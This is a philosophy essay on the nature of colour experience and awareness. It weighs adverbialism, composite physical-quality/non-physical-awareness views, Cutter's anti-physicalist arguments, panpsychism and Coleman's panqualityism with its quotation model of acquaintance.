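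Moore conceded in his reply, in the same volume, that he was now inclined to think nothing with this sort of blue could exist unperceived, any more than a headache could exist unfelt. But he still believed in sense-data.

The theory easily explains the fever case, since the woman can sense redly with or without a tomato. It is also neutral about physicalism. If sensing redly is a process in her brain, the theory comes close to Place's view that an experience of green need not be green. A dualist can accept the theory and deny that sensing redly is a brain process. Adverbialists find it harder to explain why the redness seems to be on the table, since a waltz does not seem to the dancer to be a feature of something an arm's length away. Ducasse's comparison is most convincing for pains and tastes, which we readily think of as ways of feeling, and least convincing for shapes. Plates are round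 when nobody is looking, and the woman seems to be aware of the same roundness that plates have.

A recent related theory avoids part of this problem. *Sensing Bluely*, a post on The Brains Blog, proposes that colours belong to the interactions between objects and perceivers, not to either one, so that we see distant mountains "bluely". This brings the object back into the account, but it makes hallucination hard to explain again, because the woman is not interacting with any tomato during her fever.

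### A red square and a green circle

Frank Jackson, when he still believed in sense-data, raised a problem for adverbialism that arises when someone sees two things at once. Suppose a woman sees a red square beside a green circle. An adverbialist will say that she senses redly, squarely, greenly and circularly. If the colours change places, so that she sees a green square beside a red circle, the adverbialist will describe her experience in the same way, even though the two experiences are plainly different.

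Moore and Russell avoid this problem. On their view, the woman in the first scene is aware of one thing that is red and square, and of another that is green and circular. Each colour goes with its shape because the same thing has both.

The adverbialist can answer by joining the adverbs, so that the woman senses red-squarely and green-circularly. This distinguishes the scenes, but someone who sees a red square and a red circle can also tell that they have something in common. If "red" is no more part of the meaning of "red-squarely" than "car" is part of the meaning of "carpet", the theory does not explain this similarity. If "red" and "square" do have separate meanings in "red-squarely", the adverbialist has to say what combines them, and the natural answer is that one thing is both red and square.

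The adverbialist could say instead that the woman has two sensings, one done redly and squarely and the other greenly and circularly. Similarly, one couple at a ball can waltz slowly while another tangoes fast, and it is clear which dance is slow. But we can tell the couples apart without mentioning how they dance, and it is not obvious how to tell the woman's two sensings apart except by what she sees. The adverbialist might distinguish them by brain activity, since different groups of neurons respond to different parts of the scene. Papineau says something similar about seeing a banana beside a lemon. This answer is workable, but we would have to wait for neuroscientists to tell us which color goes with which shape, when the woman can already see it.

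Jackson's problem therefore takes away much of the adverbial theory's appeal without refuting it. The theory was attractive because it needed only a person and her ways of sensing. But to describe seeing a square and a circle, it needs ways of sensing with as many parts as the scene, combined just as the colours and shapes are.

The problem does not show that Moore was right to believe in sense-data, either. A story can describe a red square and a green circle, and make clear which shape has which color, even if neither exists. Representationalists say experience is like this, so they can explain why the red goes with the square without supposing that the woman is aware of an inner object that is both red and square.

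## Physical qualities joined by a non-physical awareness

In Russell's 1914 theory, the patch of red is physical and only the woman's awareness of it is mental. A modern version can drop his private spaces and treat red as a physical property of the tomato's skin, perhaps a type of reflectance, and her awareness as a non-physical relation between her and that property. On this composite view, the redness quale arises when she enters that relation. Before she walks into the kitchen, the tomato is already red, but nobody feels redness. If a zombie walked in instead, it would face the same red and lack only the awareness.

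If colour is reflectance, it is easy to see why the redness seems to be out on the table and how it can affect her eyes, but harder to see why she should feel anything when it does. One reader makes this point about irreducible colours in a comment on The Brains Blog's *Colour and the Problem of Consciousness*. Even given all the physical facts, plus the facts about which things have which colours and how those colours affect the reader's brain, it still seems conceivable to him that red things could affect a zombie just as they affect him, or that someone could respond to red things as he does while having experiences like his experiences of green. The point applies at least as well to physical colours.

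### Who comes close to the view

No prominent philosopher today seems to defend exactly this combination, but several hold views that differ from it by one claim.

Langsam holds that consciousness is simple, non-physical, and a relation between a mind and an object. He complains that dualists confuse the two ends of this relation. Chalmers, for instance, lists the taste of a ripe peach as an example of conscious experience, but Langsam says that we are conscious of the taste and that only the tasting is consciousness. This suits the composite view, but Langsam adds in a footnote that colours and tastes are also simple, and therefore non-physical, although they are not mental. He ends up with three kinds of property, though he says he will continue to address his advice to dualists.

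Naive realists hold that in ordinary perception the tomato and its colour are part of what the woman's experience is like. Saran's review *Neil Mehta, A Pluralist Theory of Perception* (2026) describes them as positing a "primitive nonrepresentational relation" between perceivers and what they perceive. "Primitive" here means irreducible, which leaves open whether the relation is non-physical. A naive realist who took the relation to be non-physical and identified colours with reflectances would hold the composite view.

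Keith Allen, who wrote the post on The Brains Blog, thinks that colours are properties of objects distinct from their physical properties, so he does not hold this view. He answers the reader by combining this theory of colour with a naive realist theory of perception. He hopes that if what an experience is like depends on what it is an experience of, the colours of things will settle what colour experiences are like. But they can do so only for someone who experiences those colours. A zombie faces the same colours and experiences nothing, so Allen has to say either that the right causal contact with red is enough for awareness of it, or that awareness is a further fact.

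Neil Mehta stays neutral about whether physicalism is true. In *A Pluralist Theory of Perception* (2024), he argues that conscious perception involves two kinds of awareness at once. Someone who sees a scarlet pepper represents that particular pepper and also has what Mehta calls "deep awareness" of scarlet, which is a universal, a property that many things can share. Deep awareness reveals part of scarlet's nature rather than representing it as a sentence might. According to Mehta, representing the pepper explains how seeing differs from hallucinating, and awareness of universals explains how the two are alike.

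Brian Cutter argues that Mehta cannot stay neutral. In *Three Roads from Sensory Awareness to Dualism*, a commentary on the book, he gives three arguments against physicalism that rely on claims Mehta accepts. In one, he grants for the sake of argument that colours are physical and concludes that awareness is still non-physical. This is the best available argument for the composite view, although Cutter believes that colours are non-physical if anything has them.

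### Awareness does not depend on the past

The argument concerns hallucination. Let V be the whole way things look to the woman while she hallucinates the tomato. Cutter's example involves a yellow object, but applied to her the argument is:

1. Necessarily, anyone who has V is aware of red.
2. V is temporally intrinsic.
3. If physicalism is true, being aware of red is not temporally intrinsic.
4. So physicalism is false.

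A property is temporally intrinsic, roughly, if having it at a certain time depends only on how the world is around that time. To test for this, we can imagine a world that came into existence two minutes ago, exactly as our world was at that moment, and has matched ours since. Everyone alive here has a counterpart there. If you weigh 50 kilograms or are standing next to a round table, the same is true of your counterpart. But nobody there is 80 years old or wearing a shirt that once belonged to a lumberjack, because that world doesn't have a long enough past. Properties that depend on the future, such as holding a pen that someone will use tomorrow to sign a peace treaty, are not temporally intrinsic either.

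Cutter thinks step 1 is obvious from introspection, because we cannot conceive of an experience just like this one that does not involve awareness of red. He thinks step 2 is as plausible as the claim that being spherical is temporally intrinsic. If the woman's counterpart in the two-minute-old world has an identical brain and is lying in an identical bed, it is very hard to believe that she has no conscious experience.

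Step 3 relies on the woman hallucinating. If she were looking at a tomato, a physicalist could say that her awareness of red consists in the tomato's present effect on her. But nothing red is affecting her in the bedroom. Physicalists therefore usually say that her brain state has the function of indicating red because of what happened to her ancestors or what normally caused that state earlier in her life. Her counterpart has no ancestors and no earlier life, so on these accounts she is not aware of red.

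Physicalists already face this problem with Swampman, but Cutter's version assumes less. Step 2 allows experience to depend on the person's present surroundings as well as on what is inside the head, so a naive realist can accept it. Cutter observes that physicalists tend to divide over which of the two intuitions to keep. Tye, Dretske and Lycan keep the link between experience and qualities and reject the claim that experience does not depend on the distant past, while Block and Papineau do the reverse.

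Step 3 is open to doubt because it relies on Cutter's claim that the best physicalist theories of awareness appeal to history. Sarıhan's *Deflating the Hard Problem of Consciousness by Multiplying Explanatory Gaps* (2023) mentions an alternative, that awareness may consist in a person's present powers, defined by how her brain would respond if various qualities were in front of her. The woman in the two-minute-old world would have the same powers. Sarıhan does not claim that this works, and the obvious difficulty is that her brain state could have many causes, including red things, fevers and electrodes. Theorists who appeal to history can use past events to pick out red things as the relevant cause, but anyone who ignores history needs another reason to choose them.

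Pautz's internal grounding view is a better way out. On that view, awareness of red is irreducible but holds because of the woman's present brain state, which her counterpart shares. A physicalist who accepts this can agree with steps 1 and 2 and deny step 3. So the argument adds to Pautz's case that awareness is not tracking, but it does not show that awareness is non-physical. The remaining choice is between physicalism with basic, unexplained links between brain states and qualities, and dualism with a law of nature connecting them.

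A defender of the composite view takes the dualist option and says that a law of nature makes a person aware of red whenever her visual system is in state S. This law applies equally in the kitchen, in the bedroom and in a world without a past.

### What awareness reveals

Cutter's revelation argument starts from something that colour experience seems to teach us. Mehta imagines a person who has never experienced colour, then miraculously gains normal sight and sees scarlet, mango orange and lime green. Just by having these experiences and thinking about them, she could work out that scarlet and lime green exclude each other, that scarlet is more like mango orange than like lime green, and that anything scarlet takes up space. Mehta concludes that awareness of a colour reveals part of its essence, and that it never makes anything false about that essence seem true. Cutter argues as follows:

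1. If physicalism is true, our awareness of sensible qualities does not reveal their essences.
2. Our awareness of sensible qualities does reveal their essences, at least in part.
3. So physicalism is false.

Cutter supports step 1 by pointing out that nothing about tracking leads us to expect insight. A state can have the function of indicating a property without giving its owner any ideas about the property's nature, let alone only true ones. A physicalist could define a stronger relation, "tracking\*", that holds when someone tracks a property and also has many true impressions of its essence and no false ones. But she would have to explain why, when we track a colour, any impressions we get of its essence are always true. Cutter compares this to finding that whenever we stood next to an object, we had many true impressions of its essence and no false ones.

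This comparison helps Cutter only if the impressions are as reliable as Mehta thinks. Cutter says his argument probably doesn't need infallibility, only that awareness generally puts a thoughtful person in a position to know something about a colour's essence. But a physicalist could explain that much. If the visual system represents every colour by its position on the same few scales, as Byrne and Hilbert propose, a thoughtful person could learn by comparing her experiences that scarlet is closer to orange than to green, without any further insight into what scarlet is.

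The argument is also awkward for the composite view. If red is a type of reflectance, awareness of red evidently does not reveal this, since people saw red for thousands of years before anyone thought of reflectance. That omission is not a problem in itself, because Mehta's revelation is only partial. But to many people who reflect on the look of red, it seems that nothing could be red just by having certain physical properties. If awareness never misleads us about essences, red is non-physical. So a defender of the composite view can accept a modest form of revelation, but not an infallible one. Langsam offers a modest form, on which consciousness by its nature gives people the power to form true beliefs about the things they are conscious of, such as that this thing is red. This power need not extend to knowing what red ultimately is.

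Mehta does not seem to have published a reply to Cutter, but his earlier work suggests one. According to the abstracts on PhilArchive, his 2012 dissertation treats experiences as representations of physical, partly mind-dependent properties of objects or of one's own body. In *How to Explain the Explanatory Gap* (2013), he grants that truths about experience are much harder to derive from physics than truths about ordinary large objects, but still rejects the anti-physicalist conclusion. In a 2017 paper, he looks for one general explanation of such gaps, which he thinks also arise for moral norms and for what thoughts are about. A physicalist could similarly say that physical facts only seem unable to produce awareness that reveals essences. This would remove one of Cutter's reasons for step 1, but it would not answer the argument from history, which relies on what existing physicalist theories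 imply rather than on what seems impossible.

*Fathoming the Depth of Awareness* (2025) attacks the starting point. It argues that deep awareness is mainly supposed to explain why there are hard problems of consciousness, and that this explanation is false, as is the claim that experiences reveal essences. It also denies that when someone is deeply aware of scarlet, scarlet itself is part of what her experience is like. If that is right, it is a problem for every composite view, because all of them hold that the quality is part of the quale.

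### Where the red is in a hallucination

If the quale consists of a physical red and an awareness of it, the fevered woman must be aware of a physical red, and there may be none in her bedroom.

Many naive realists reply that she is not aware of any red. Her experience in the fever lacks the relation that her experience in the kitchen had, but she can't tell the two apart. These naive realists then have to explain why the fevered experience seems reddish at all. If a brain state is enough to explain this, then since the same state occurs in the kitchen, the tomato's own colour seems to contribute nothing to her experience there. A naive realist could instead say that the fevered woman is aware of something red that she saw in the past. But people can presumably hallucinate shades they have never seen.

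Mehta's theory gives the composite view a better answer. On this theory, the feverish woman is aware of the universal red, which exists whether or not anything in the bedroom has it. Mehta offers a physicalist explanation of how this could happen. A person's ancestors developed a capacity to be aware of scarlet when they encountered scarlet things, and she can exercise that inherited capacity even if she has never encountered anything scarlet herself. Someone who thinks awareness is non-physical does not need this explanation, because she can appeal to her law connecting state S with awareness of red. She also has an advantage over Pautz, since on her view many things are red, though nothing in the bedroom is.

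Umrao Sethi (2021) raises an old objection to answers of this kind, citing C. D. Broad and H. H. Price, two twentieth-century defenders of sense-data. Price wrote that we sense "a red something", a particular case of redness, not redness itself. It seems to the woman that something red is right there, not that she is in touch with an abstract property. According to Pautz (2024), in *Perception and illusion*, Sethi also thinks that experiencing a colour can enable someone to know what the colour is like only if it is actually present in her experience. Pautz rejects this because he believes experience only represents colours.

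Sethi's objection is powerful against the view that hallucination is only awareness of a universal. But Mehta thinks the woman also represents a particular thing as being in front of her, which in the fever is false. Because she is also deeply aware of red, it seems to her that something red is there. Sethi doubts that representation can explain how vivid colour is in experience, because philosophers introduced the idea to explain how beliefs can be true or false. On Mehta's theory, however, awareness explains the vividness, and representation explains only why a particular thing seems to be there.

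The composite theorist has another reason to resist Sethi's principle. If a red thing must be present whenever someone experiences red, there has to be one in the bedroom, and since no physical object there is red, it would have to be something like a sense-datum. A sense-datum does not reflect light, so its red could not be a type of reflectance. A composite theorist who accepted the principle would therefore have to give up the claim that the qualities are physical.

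If the universal is enough for the redness in the fever, however, it should also be enough in the kitchen. The tomato then causes the woman's brain state, but its own red is not part of her quale. The quale still has a physical part, in that it involves a property that things can have and physicists can measure. But the view seemed to imply something stronger, that she is in direct contact with the colour on the tomato.

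#### Awareness of one's own experience

Giustina offers another way to deal with the missing red. In *Acquaintance and the Qualitative Character of Conscious Intentional States*, she defines acquaintance as a direct awareness that does not rest on inference or on awareness of anything else, and that is not produced by a causal process. Many of its defenders think the object of acquaintance is part of the awareness. A person can represent something that does not exist, but she cannot be acquainted with it. By this definition, the fevered woman is not acquainted with a tomato. She may not be acquainted with one in the kitchen either, since seeing it requires light to reach her eyes and neurons to fire.

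Giustina suggests that the woman is instead acquainted with her own experience. If a picture of a yellow banana flashes up too briefly for her to notice it, her visual system may represent yellow without there being anything it is like for her. So representing a colour does not by itself produce a felt quality. On Giustina's account, the felt quality arises when the woman is acquainted with her state's property of representing yellow. Benj Hellie, Kenneth Williford, Joseph Levine and Coleman have defended other theories on which a mental state is conscious only if its owner is acquainted with it, mostly to explain why an experience is always an experience for someone.

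This is a theory about the structure of experience, and physicalists can accept it if they can explain acquaintance physically. Papineau and Balog have used acquaintance to defend physicalism, and Coleman has proposed a physical model of it. But someone who thinks representation is tracking and acquaintance is non-physical will hold a composite view, with the physical part in the brain instead of on the tomato.

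On this version the hallucination is no longer a problem, because in both cases the woman has a state that represents red and can be acquainted with it. But a message in Morse code can represent red without being red, so it is not obvious why acquaintance with the property of *representing* red should feel like red on a table. Also, if the state represents red only because of its evolutionary history, Cutter's argument applies again. In the two-minute-old world, the woman's state would not represent anything, so acquaintance with it could not produce any redness.

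### When the brain makes a difference

In Pautz's example, Maxwell seems to experience orange and Twin Maxwell pure red, although the squares they see reflect light identically. A composite theorist has to say whether the men differ in the quality they are aware of or in the awareness itself.

Suppose Maxwell and his twin are aware of the same physical quality in different ways, so that Maxwell's awareness is orangish and his twin's is reddish. Then the difference between the felt colours lies in the awareness, and the physical colour does not help explain it. This is very close to ordinary property dualism. Placing the difference in the awareness is more plausible for the strength of a pain. When Severe feels an injury more intensely than Mild does, perhaps both are aware of the same damage and Severe's awareness is stronger. But the difference between orange and pure red is not a difference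 in strength.

Maxwell and his twin might instead be aware of different physical qualities. Every surface belongs to many types of reflectance at once, just as a ball that is under ten centimetres across is also under twenty. The composite theorist can say that one law of nature links Maxwell's channel state to one of these types, and another links his twin's state to a different type. A tracking theorist cannot say this, because the two states track the same property. This is an advantage of taking awareness to be non-physical.

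This answer implies that a single surface can be both orange and pure red, if the men's squares are alike and each man is right about his own. These seem to conflict as colours, though they need not conflict as types of reflectance. The composite theorist could instead accept that some perceivers are wrong, but would then face Pautz's worry about luck again. Sarıhan, who thinks that the qualities we experience really are on objects, defends an "imperfect realism" of this kind, on which error about colours may be widespread.

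### Cutter's colour dilemma

A defender of the composite view can welcome Cutter's argument from history, but his remaining argument is directed at both halves of physicalism:

1. If things really have colours, physicalism is false.
2. If nothing has colours, there is no plausible physicalist account of our awareness of them, so physicalism is false.
3. So physicalism is false.

In support of step 2, Cutter argues that physicalists have to explain awareness of a quality by some physical response to things that have it. They can allow a few exceptions. Suppose an animal has an internal dial that tracks temperature, with equal steps on the dial matching equal steps in temperature. If the dial goes low enough, some settings may represent temperatures below absolute zero, which nothing has. Similarly, someone could perhaps be aware of a shade of blue that nothing has, because her visual system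 responds to the neighbouring shades. But the dial represents temperature, rather than volume or brightness, only because it responds to some real temperatures. If nothing had any colour, nothing would connect our brain states with colours in particular.

We would still be related to colours in trivial ways. For example, a mathematical function assigns blue to everything on earth, so everyone on earth bears some relation to blue. But nobody thinks this relation makes us aware of blue, and Cutter calls any attempt to build awareness out of such relations a "silly gimmick".

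Someone who holds the composite view already believes that awareness is non-physical, so she can accept step 2. Step 1 threatens her view because it implies that the red on the tomato is non-physical. Cutter supports step 1 with arguments that parallel the usual ones about experience. Sarıhan describes a "zombie object", which is physically just like a green object but has no colour. If we can conceive of this, the colours of things do not follow logically from their physical properties. Other arguments aim to show that colours have features which no physical property has, such as the way they resemble one another. Cutter counted about ten of these in an earlier paper.

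The composite theorist has to explain why imaginary cases count against physicalism about awareness but not about colour. She can reply that when we try to imagine a colourless tomato, we only imagine one whose red nobody is aware of, or one that looks grey to everyone. The tomato could still be red, just as a liquid that looks like water could be something else. The same reply doesn't work for awareness. We can't say that a zombie has the redness and merely isn't aware of it, because the zombie lacks the awareness itself. This justifies treating the two cases differently, and it is probably the best reason for holding the view.

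This reply does not help with the arguments about resemblance, which do not depend on imagining anything. To answer those, she would have to accept Byrne and Hilbert's four colour quantities or something like them, or say that the resemblances belong to the awareness and not to the colours.

Some philosophers think that colour poses a harder problem than consciousness. Byrne (2006), in *Color and the Mind-Body Problem*, denies that there is a hard problem of consciousness. He thinks that if there is a hard problem at all, it is to reconcile the world as it appears to us with the world as scientists describe it. On the standard account of the problem, we have reason to identify something with a familiar natural phenomenon but cannot see how the two could be identical. Sundström (2007), in *Colour and consciousness*, argues that this account is right for colour but not for consciousness. A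 composite theorist needs such an identity to be credible for colour but not for awareness.

### Mary already knew about awareness

Mary has only ever seen black, white and grey things, so she has always stood in the awareness relation to some qualities. She can think about this relation from her own case, as the one she has to the grey of her desk. If red is a type of reflectance, she also knows all about red from her books. If her teachers then tell her that people outside have the same relation to red, she knows the non-physical fact about them before she leaves the room.

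So when she sees the tomato, she does not seem to learn any new non-physical fact. Allen suggests that she learns what the redness of the apple or tomato is like, rather than anything about herself. If that redness is physical, she has learned about a physical property in a new way, as physicalists who appeal to phenomenal concepts have long said. Alternatively, she may come to know red itself by being aware of it, without learning any further fact. Russell called this knowledge by acquaintance, and Giustina notes that several philosophers have recently revived the idea.

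So Mary's discovery does not support the composite view. If it shows that anything is non-physical, that is most likely the red, since that was what her room lacked. The composite theorist has to rely on zombies, who lack awareness altogether, and on the argument from history.

### What the awareness does

The composite view solves part of the causal problem. If the tomato's redness is a type of reflectance, it affects the light that reaches the woman's eyes, and so helps explain why she reaches out. Property dualists find it much harder to say this about a non-physical redness in her head.

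But the woman's awareness of the red is non-physical, and the same light would move a zombie's hand in the same way. She reached for the tomato because it was red, but it is unclear whether she also did so because she was aware of its colour.

Langsam rejects causal closure and gives awareness a causal role in rational belief. He thinks a belief is rational only if something causes it intelligibly, meaning that we could see just by reflecting on the cause why it should produce such a belief. Physical causes are not like this, because we have to discover by observation what they bring about. By contrast, being conscious of a red thing intelligibly gives someone the power to believe that the thing is red, and being conscious of a proposition gives her the power to notice what follows from it. He concludes that only conscious beings can have rational beliefs.

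This gives awareness an important role if beliefs need intelligible causes to be rational. But people usually count a belief as rational if it responds to evidence, and a physical system may be able to do that. Langsam says he doesn't defend his account of rationality. If the woman's neurons would have led her to say "that's red" even without her awareness, her awareness may justify what she says but does not explain why she says it.

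### Savings and costs

Someone who accepts non-physical awareness has to decide whether to accept non-physical colours too. Cutter (2022) argues that attributing irreducible colours to objects would bring little benefit, since colour experience would remain a mystery, and would have enormous theoretical disadvantages. If we need irreducible properties somewhere, he thinks it far more plausible to attribute them to the perceiver. His argument supports the composite view over a dualism that makes both the red and the awareness non-physical, but it equally supports Pautz's view that nothing has the red we are aware of.

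The composite view is more economical than property dualism, because its defenders need only one non-physical relation rather than a different non-physical quality for every shade, taste and smell. They can also use physical differences between colours, sounds and smells to help explain why these feel so unlike one another. Sarıhan makes a similar point about irreducible qualities on objects. He finds it puzzling that small variations in the brain's electrical activity could produce things as different as colour and sound, and less puzzling that different properties of objects could underlie them. Evidence from pain and taste weakens this second advantage, because how alike experiences feel within a single sense seems to depend more on the brain's response than on the stimulus.

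The composite view also faces a problem that full physicalism and full dualism avoid. Chalmers hopes for simple basic laws that connect the brain with experience. On the composite view, a basic law would connect state S with a type of reflectance, but these types are a jumble from a physicist's point of view. This does not matter to Byrne and Hilbert, who do not put the types into any basic law, and a dualist can have a law that mentions a simple red instead. A composite theorist seems to need a basic law that mentions the jumble, and it would be very odd if nature had such a law.

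## Qualities in matter, with awareness built from physical parts

A philosopher can reverse the division by treating red as a basic quality that physical theory leaves out, and the woman's awareness of red as made up of ordinary physical parts of her brain. The philosopher then needs no basic law about reflectances, but has to explain where this red is and how a brain could become aware of it. The best-developed answer is that the red belongs to matter itself.

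### What physicists leave out

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell argued that physics describes only the structure of the physical world. Mihálik (2020), in *Panqualityism, Awareness and the Explanatory Gap*, borrows an example from the philosopher Philip Goff. When physicists say that an electron has negative charge, they mean that it repels other negatively charged things and attracts positively charged ones. This describes what electrons do, just as the rules of chess specify how a bishop moves but not whether it is made of wood or ivory.

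Russellian monists make three claims, the first of which is Russell's:

1. Physicists describe only the structure of matter, meaning how its basic parts behave and are related.
2. These parts also have an inner nature, which underlies that behaviour. Philosophers call the properties that make it up "quiddities".
3. Quiddities help to make up consciousness.

A physicalist can accept claim 1 and reject claim 2 by saying there is nothing more to an electron than what it does. Many people find it hard to believe that there could be behaviour without something that behaves, but this is an intuition, not a result of physics.

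If all three claims are true, Russellian monists can answer the zombie argument by saying that zombies are inconceivable once we include the quiddities. They can also say that redness affects behaviour without any gap in the brain's physical causes, because physicists describe what charge does and the quiddity is the thing that does it.

This answer to the causal problem is limited, because electrons would presumably behave the same way with different quiddities, just as a bishop moves diagonally whether it is wood or ivory. So the redness may help to move the woman's hand, but a greenness in the same role would have moved it just as well.

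### Small experiences and large ones

On the panpsychist version of Russellian monism, quiddities are experiences. An electron has an extremely simple experience, and the woman's experience of the tomato consists of many simple ones. Galen Strawson's 2006 defence of the view did much to revive it. Panpsychists need not believe that coffee cups are conscious, since they can say that small experiences form a larger one only when matter is organised in a special way, as in a brain.

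Their main difficulty is the combination problem. The Roman poet Lucretius objected that if atoms could feel, combining them would produce only a crowd of living things. William James made a similar point in 1890. Goff's modern version runs roughly as follows:

1. For any group of conscious subjects, it is conceivable that they exist, with all their experiences, and that no further subject does.
2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
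3. So the small subjects in the woman's brain do not guarantee that there is a larger subject who sees red.

Panpsychists cannot easily reject step 2, because most of them reason the same way about zombies when they reject ordinary physicalism. Goff suggests instead that small subjects may stand in a special relation, "phenomenal bonding", that guarantees the existence of a larger subject. Chalmers proposes that this relation is co-consciousness, which holds between experiences when someone has them together.

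Coleman (2016), in *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism*, replies that this describes the result panpsychists want without explaining it. If two people have been co-punched, we can ask who punched them. Likewise, if two experiences are co-conscious, we can ask who is conscious of both, and the answer is the larger subject whose existence was in question. He contrasts phenomenal bonding with the bonds in water, where oxygen and hydrogen share electrons because of what each atom is like. Nothing about a conscious subject, he argues, suggests how it could merge with another.

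Coleman also thinks that bonding would make the small subjects unnecessary. If the relation produces a larger subject by definition, it could do so by joining qualities that nobody feels. The small subjects, which were supposed to explain the large one, would then contribute nothing to the explanation.

Mendelovici, in *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone*, argues that other theories face similar problems, such as explaining how several experiences form a single unified one. She suggests that we don't know some key facts about mental combination. This is a fair defence against physicalists, who cannot explain the unity of experience either. But in the earlier *Combination for Panpsychists*, Coleman points out that panpsychism is attractive mainly because it is supposed to make the origin of minds intelligible. If combination is a mystery, panpsychism fails to do this,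 even if its rivals do no better.

### Qualities that nobody feels

Coleman's own theory, panqualityism, holds that the inner nature of matter consists of qualities like the redness the woman experiences, but that these qualities can exist without anyone experiencing them. The theory has no small subjects, so it avoids the combination problem for subjects. Chalmers took the name "panqualityism" from the philosopher Herbert Feigl, who credited it to S. C. Pepper. Ernst Mach, James and Russell held related views.

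The view requires that unfelt qualities make sense, and many philosophers think they do not. An unfelt redness can sound as incoherent as an unfelt headache. In *A Panqualityist Manifesto*, Coleman says this reaction consistently surprises him, since few philosophers have trouble understanding naive realism. Naive realists think the redness the woman experiences belongs to the tomato and remains when she closes her eyes. So they already believe in a redness that nobody is experiencing.

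Coleman thinks we also have everyday evidence of unfelt qualities. A migraine can last for days, although the sufferer does not always feel it. A pain can wake someone, so it must have existed before she felt it. A person may be angry all day and learn this only when a friend tells her. Coleman uses these cases against panpsychists, who would have to explain how a mental state made entirely of conscious ingredients could itself be unconscious.

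Some philosophers say that unfelt anger is only a tendency to feel angry. Coleman replies that a tendency to explode is not an explosion, so a tendency to have a mental state is not a mental state. He is right, but this doesn't show that there was any anger, in the qualitative sense, during the hours when none was felt. Perhaps a condition of the nervous system lasted all day and produced the feeling from time to time. The migraine cases are compatible with both descriptions.

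The comparison with naive realism is the better argument, and it works for colours, but it is much less convincing for pain because hardly anyone thinks of pain as something we encounter in the world. Moore at first insisted that blue could exist unperceived, but he came to doubt it because he compared blue with a headache. A panqualityist who finds unfelt pain incredible could restrict the theory to colours and sounds, but would then need a separate theory of pain.

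### How a few qualities could make all the others

Physicists recognise only a small number of basic properties, such as mass, charge and spin. If each has one quality as its inner nature, a few basic qualities have to produce every colour, smell and pain. Chalmers calls this the palette problem.

A few ingredients can combine in a huge number of ways, so the sheer number of qualities we experience is not a serious obstacle. Coleman adds that if string theory is true, the basic things in nature can vibrate in countless ways, and each kind of vibration might have its own quality. It is harder to see how the same ingredients could make things as different as the look of a tomato and the smell of a rose. The cells that process sights and those that process smells consist of the same kinds of particle. John Foster asked how rearranging "pain-particles" could yield a visual experience.

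Lucretius noticed a related difficulty. If the basic parts of matter have definite qualities and keep them when they combine, those qualities should show up in whatever they make. A perfumer, for example, starts with an oil that has as little smell as possible, because any smell of its own would taint the perfume.

Coleman thinks that red and white can make pink, and that both survive in it as contributions. If we could take away the red, the pink would go too. Chalmers objects that this makes sense only if the red and the white are in the same place, whereas two particles have their qualities separately. Coleman replies that entangled particles may share their qualities, just as they share a joint quantum state that cannot be split into one state for each particle. This is speculative, and he does not claim that entanglement alone is enough to blend the qualities.

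Coleman explains how colours and smells could share ingredients by adopting Charles Hartshorne's view that all felt qualities lie on one continuum. We find it hard to separate taste from smell, and someone falling asleep may be unsure whether she heard a thump or felt it. Other senses seem unrelated, but perhaps only because we don't experience the qualities in between. Sharks might experience some of them through their electric sense.

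Coleman also imagines a creature whose every sensation is what we would call a colour. It experiences only reds in sight, blues in touch and greens in smell. Because no shade occurs in more than one sense, the creature would probably conclude, wrongly, that sight and touch have nothing in common. A being with a much wider range of sensations might think we are making the same mistake about colours and smells.

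The creature shows that two kinds of quality can seem unrelated to someone and still belong to one range, but it gives us no reason to think that red and the smell of roses do. The example of pink is also less helpful than it looks, because red and white paint make pink through the way the mixture reflects light, and it is debatable whether the pink we experience contains red or only resembles it. Coleman admits that we probably cannot imagine the basic qualities, and he hopes that some future genius will deduce them from the ones we know. Until then, panqualityists are in a similar position to physicalists who hope that neuroscientists will explain redness.

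### Awareness as quotation

Even if the palette problem has a solution, and a state of the woman's visual cortex really is red when she looks at the tomato, panqualityists still have to explain what makes the red felt. The redness alone doesn't make her aware of red, just as being blue doesn't make Moore's blue bead aware of blue.

In 2016 Coleman relied on David Rosenthal's theory that a mental state is conscious when its owner has a suitable thought about it, but Rosenthal's own version would not suit a panqualityist. Thoughts can be mistaken, and Rosenthal says that someone in a purple sensory state who thinks it is yellow would experience yellow. In *Natural Acquaintance* (2019), Coleman objects that on this account we are never in touch with our sensory states, only with what our thoughts represent them to be. He compares it to projecting a picture of a purple painting onto the painting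 itself, which would leave a viewer well informed about the painting but unable to see it. The consequence would be worse for a panqualityist, because the qualities in the brain would play no part in what anyone feels.

Coleman's alternative, which he had been developing since about 2014, is that the woman's thought contains the red state instead of representing it. He models this on quotation, where a sentence can report what someone wrote by displaying the word itself between quotation marks. He borrows a more exact comparison from John Searle, who imagined a speaker leaving a gap in a sentence for a bird to fill with its song, so that the sentence is about that very sound. Coleman proposes that the brain has a structure that works like a pair of quotation marks, and that a sensory state becomes felt when it fills the gap between them.

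Coleman holds that the sensory state is literally, physically inside the larger state, as a painting is inside its frame. Without a sensory state inside it, the larger state gives no experience, because there is nothing to be aware of, and a sensory state outside any such larger state is unfelt. Coleman's model differs from Papineau's idea that concepts of experience work like quotation marks, because Papineau's concepts contain states that are already felt, while Coleman wants to explain how a state comes to be felt.

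To show how a brain could work like this, Coleman uses Todd Feinberg's distinction between two kinds of hierarchy. In an army, the privates send reports to the general, but they are not parts of him, and he can act on a report after the private who sent it has died. In a living thing, the cells are parts of the whole and have to stay in place. Neuroscientists often describe vision as like an army, with early neurons passing signals to later ones that then represent the scene. Feinberg suggests that it is more like an organism, so the neurons that respond to the lines and colours of a face remain parts of the finished visual state.

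Coleman argues that his model has the main features that philosophers attribute to acquaintance:

- Awareness of the red is direct, because it does not depend on awareness of anything else, such as a representation.
- It requires no concepts. Someone can be aware of a shade without classifying it.
- It cannot misrepresent the red, because it does not represent the red at all.
- The awareness and the red are two things, since either can exist without the other, but they are not wholly separate, because one is inside the other.

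He concludes that acquaintance could have a physical implementation, so physicalists need not deny it and dualists cannot use it as evidence for their view. He doesn't claim to have shown that acquaintance is physical. Meeting someone is an ordinary relation, but a person who met her great-grandfather in heaven would not stand in a physical relation to him. In the same way, a dualist could adopt the quotation model and say that the qualities or the awareness of them is non-physical.

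The model explains the fever case because the woman's visual cortex is in the same red state in bed as in the kitchen, and the same kind of frame encloses it. It also explains why we feel only some of the qualities in our bodies, a question Heil left open. The woman's liver has qualities too, but no frame encloses them. She cannot feel her neighbour's qualities because they are in a different brain.

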